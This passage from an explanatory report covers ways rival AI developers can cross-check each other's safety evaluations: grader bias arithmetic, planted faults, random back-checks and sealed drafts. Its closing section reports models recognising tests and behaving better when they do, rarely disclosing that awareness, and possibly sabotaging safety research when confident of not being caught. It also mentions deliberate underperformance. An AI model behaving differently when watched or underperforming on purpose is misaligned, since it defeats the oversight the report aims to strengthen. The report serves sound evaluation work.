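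Two rivals can follow that guidance by having each developer approve the scaffold for its own model while both use the same scoring rules. They could also start with a few items on which the developer has already published a score, since a large discrepancy would suggest a fault in the set-up before it affected the main test. However, a developer might quietly add an instruction that makes its model behave unusually well. Evaluators can guard against this by insisting on the scaffold that customers receive, or by publishing results with and without the developer's changes.

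The network's third exercise, on AI agents, measured how much results vary by chance. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that two models attempted each of 79 hacking tasks ten times. One model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 49% of the tasks, and the other did so on 57%. A back-check that ran each task only once could therefore easily contradict an honestly reported result. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five attempts per task would have been a sensible minimum for these tasks. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which covers the second exercise, also reports that repeated runs make results easier to reproduce.

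Nine members took part in the third exercise, but they did not each replicate the tests. In the main tests on fraud and leaks of private data, Singapore ran the models once per language, and the others mostly translated tasks and judged the answers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found that in all three exercises the institutes in charge also ran the models. Kenya wrote new tasks for the third exercise, but there is no record that it ran a model.

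Outsiders can rarely even attempt to replicate published results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Of the scores examined, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 comparisons, although some of those gaps are probably due to chance. No entry included a link to a preregistration, but the source databases may not record such links.

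### Separating home bias from a real difference

Suppose developers A and B each run their own automated grader on the same set of answers and get these failure rates.

| | A's answers | B's answers | Gap (B minus A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's grader | 10% | 18% | 8 points |
| B's grader | 15% | 14% | −1 point |

Each grader scores its own developer's model higher. Let g be the real gap between the models, and let a and b be the home biases of A's and B's graders, meaning the number of points by which each grader shifts the gap in its own developer's favour.

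1. A's grader shows the real gap plus its own bias, so g + a = 8.
2. B's grader shows the real gap minus its own bias, so g − b = −1.
3. If the biases are equal, a = b. Adding the two equations gives 2g = 7, so the real gap is 3.5 points.
4. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives a + b = 9, so each bias is 4.5 points.

A strict grader that adds the same number of points to both developers' failure rates does not affect this calculation, because the extra points cancel out in the gap between the rates.

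The result depends heavily on the assumption that the two biases are equal. Without it, there are two equations and three unknowns. The biases, a and b, still add up to 9, but the real gap is 3.5 − (a − b)/2, so each point of difference between them changes the gap by half a point.

| Bias of A's grader | Bias of B's grader | Real gap |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | −1 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
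| 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 0 | 9 | 8 |

If neither grader favours the rival, the real gap is between −1 and 8 points. B's model probably fails more often, but A's could be slightly worse. Averaging the two graders' results would hide this uncertainty.

Hiding the models' names from the graders is easy and may reduce a and b, but earlier experiments found that a grader can still favour a familiar style. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) compared seven graders' scores before and after they were told who had written an answer. On factual questions, only one of 18 pairings of grader and author showed a statistically significant change, which is what chance alone would produce. On political questions and matters of preference, two of 18 did. With only 58 questions, the experiment could have missed moderate effects.

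People who do not know which model wrote an answer can supply the missing third measurement. If they read 200 random answers from each developer, the margin of error on the gap is about 7 points, which is too wide to choose between most rows of the table. With 1,000 answers each, it falls to about 3 points. They can work more efficiently by reading mainly the answers on which the two graders disagree, plus a smaller sample of the rest in case both graders make the same mistake.

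### Human review and planted faults

The agent exercise shows why human review is needed even when no grader has a home bias. Depending on the language, one automated grader disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of the tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The graders were usually too lenient. For example, some passed an agent that began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, which people counted as a failure. In Mandarin, however, both graders were stricter than the human reviewers.

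Organisers kept the graders' verdicts on a separate sheet so that they would not influence the reviewers, a change participants had requested after the previous round. The reviewers disagreed on some tasks, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Two rivals should agree on how to judge such cases before anyone sees the results. Someone outside the companies should also choose the sample of transcripts, since a company could pick the ones its grader judged correctly.

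Reviewing answers can correct the grades but cannot show how many faults an evaluator never came across. To estimate that, an outsider can plant known faults, for instance by training a model to misbehave in particular situations. Suppose the outsider plants 20 faults and the evaluator finds 14 of them, along with 35 genuine ones. If the evaluator also found 70% of the genuine faults, there are about 50 of them and it missed about 15. This estimate is rough, because with only 20 planted faults the real rate could be from about 46% to 88%, which would put the total between 40 and 77. Planted faults may also be easier to find than genuine ones.

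Planted faults could also test the evaluator's honesty. If the evaluator logged a planted fault in a rival's model but left it out of its draft, the outsider has caught an omission. The outsider would have to reveal the planted faults before publication so that the public did not mistake them for real ones.

The AI Security Institute similarly checked an automated cheating detector against examples of cheating that staff had identified by hand. It used them to estimate how many cases the detector missed, then presented its counts as minimum figures. In December 2025 it also published an auditing game in which it evaluated ten methods of detecting models that deliberately underperform.

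### Back-checks and sealed drafts

In a back-check of findings, an independent team examines whether the evidence supports what the evaluator wrote. Suppose a developer reports 50 findings about a rival and has softened five of them. The team re-examines ten findings, chosen at random. It misses all five softened findings only if they are all among the 40 it did not re-examine, which has a probability of 40/50 × 39/49 × 38/48 × 37/47 × 36/46, or about 31%. The chance of catching at least one is therefore about 69%.

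| Softened findings out of 50 | Chance of catching one if the team checks 10 | If it checks 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 36% | 64% |
| 5 | 69% | 93% |

These figures assume that the team always recognises a softened finding. If it does so only half the time, the 69% falls to about 42%. That is still above the 30% that ended mutual leniency in the earlier example, where exposure was very damaging. But a random sample of ten will probably miss a single softened finding, so the team should always check the most serious findings and sample the rest.

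The developer must commit to its list of findings before anyone draws the sample. Otherwise, it could correct the sampled findings before they are checked. The developer can lock the list with a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes how a party can publish a commitment to some information and later "open" it to reveal that information.

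In a common version, a program turns the document and a long random number into a short code, and the developer publishes the code. Later it releases the document and the random number, and anyone can run the program on them again. If even a comma has changed, the codes will not match. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) names two requirements. The code must reveal nothing about the document, and it must be impossible for anyone to find a second document that fits the same code. The random number matters most for short records, because without it anyone could uncover a sealed score from 0 to 10 by trying all eleven possibilities.

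Before they exchange results, two developers could seal their first drafts instead of giving them to an outsider, and open them later to compare with the published reports. If a draft contained dangerous details, they could show it only to an outsider. A company could refuse to open its draft, but everyone would see the refusal.

Pardasani and Singh propose sealing each score, so that a grader commits to it before learning who wrote the answer. They use a blockchain, a shared public ledger, to record the order of events, although any trusted public timestamp would probably do. Sealing cannot prove that the grader did not already know or guess the author. It also does not help if a developer softens its findings before sealing them, or seals several different drafts and opens the most convenient one. The parties should therefore agree to seal one draft each by a set deadline, and keep the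 full logs for later checks.

### When the model recognises the test

All these checks concern the behaviour of evaluators, and they can fail together if the model recognises a test and behaves differently as a result. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites British government tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. Yet the model disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Reading transcripts for such remarks would therefore miss most cases.

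The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model mistakes ordinary use for a test, because a model that called everything a test would score 100%. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, all the models did little better than chance at telling real programming sessions at the institute from simulated ones on ordinary tasks. The two results may differ because these simulations were unusually realistic. Souly and colleagues caution that a model might sabotage safety research only when highly confident it would not be caught, and that their tests would miss such a model.

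Agreement between evaluators is good evidence that neither is biased, but much weaker evidence that the model is safe, because the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model does something harmful in 10% of real cases but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. An honest evaluator will measure a rate of about 2%. A rival with a different grader will get about the same rate, and a back-check will confirm both results. Even if the developers have registered their tests, hidden the names and published everything, their joint finding will be too low by a factor of five.

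Apollo Research argues that this problem will become harder to detect as models get better at concealing what they know. Evaluators can reduce it by making tests more realistic. In the agent exercise, some models noticed that their tools were simulated, and one helped to create a false identity while advising that such simulations be used responsibly. Evaluators can also run the same task with and without obvious signs that it is a test. If a model misbehaves in 2% of runs with the signs and 6% without them, the 2% figure is clearly unreliable, and the 6% figure may also be too low because the model may still recognise some of the disguised tests.
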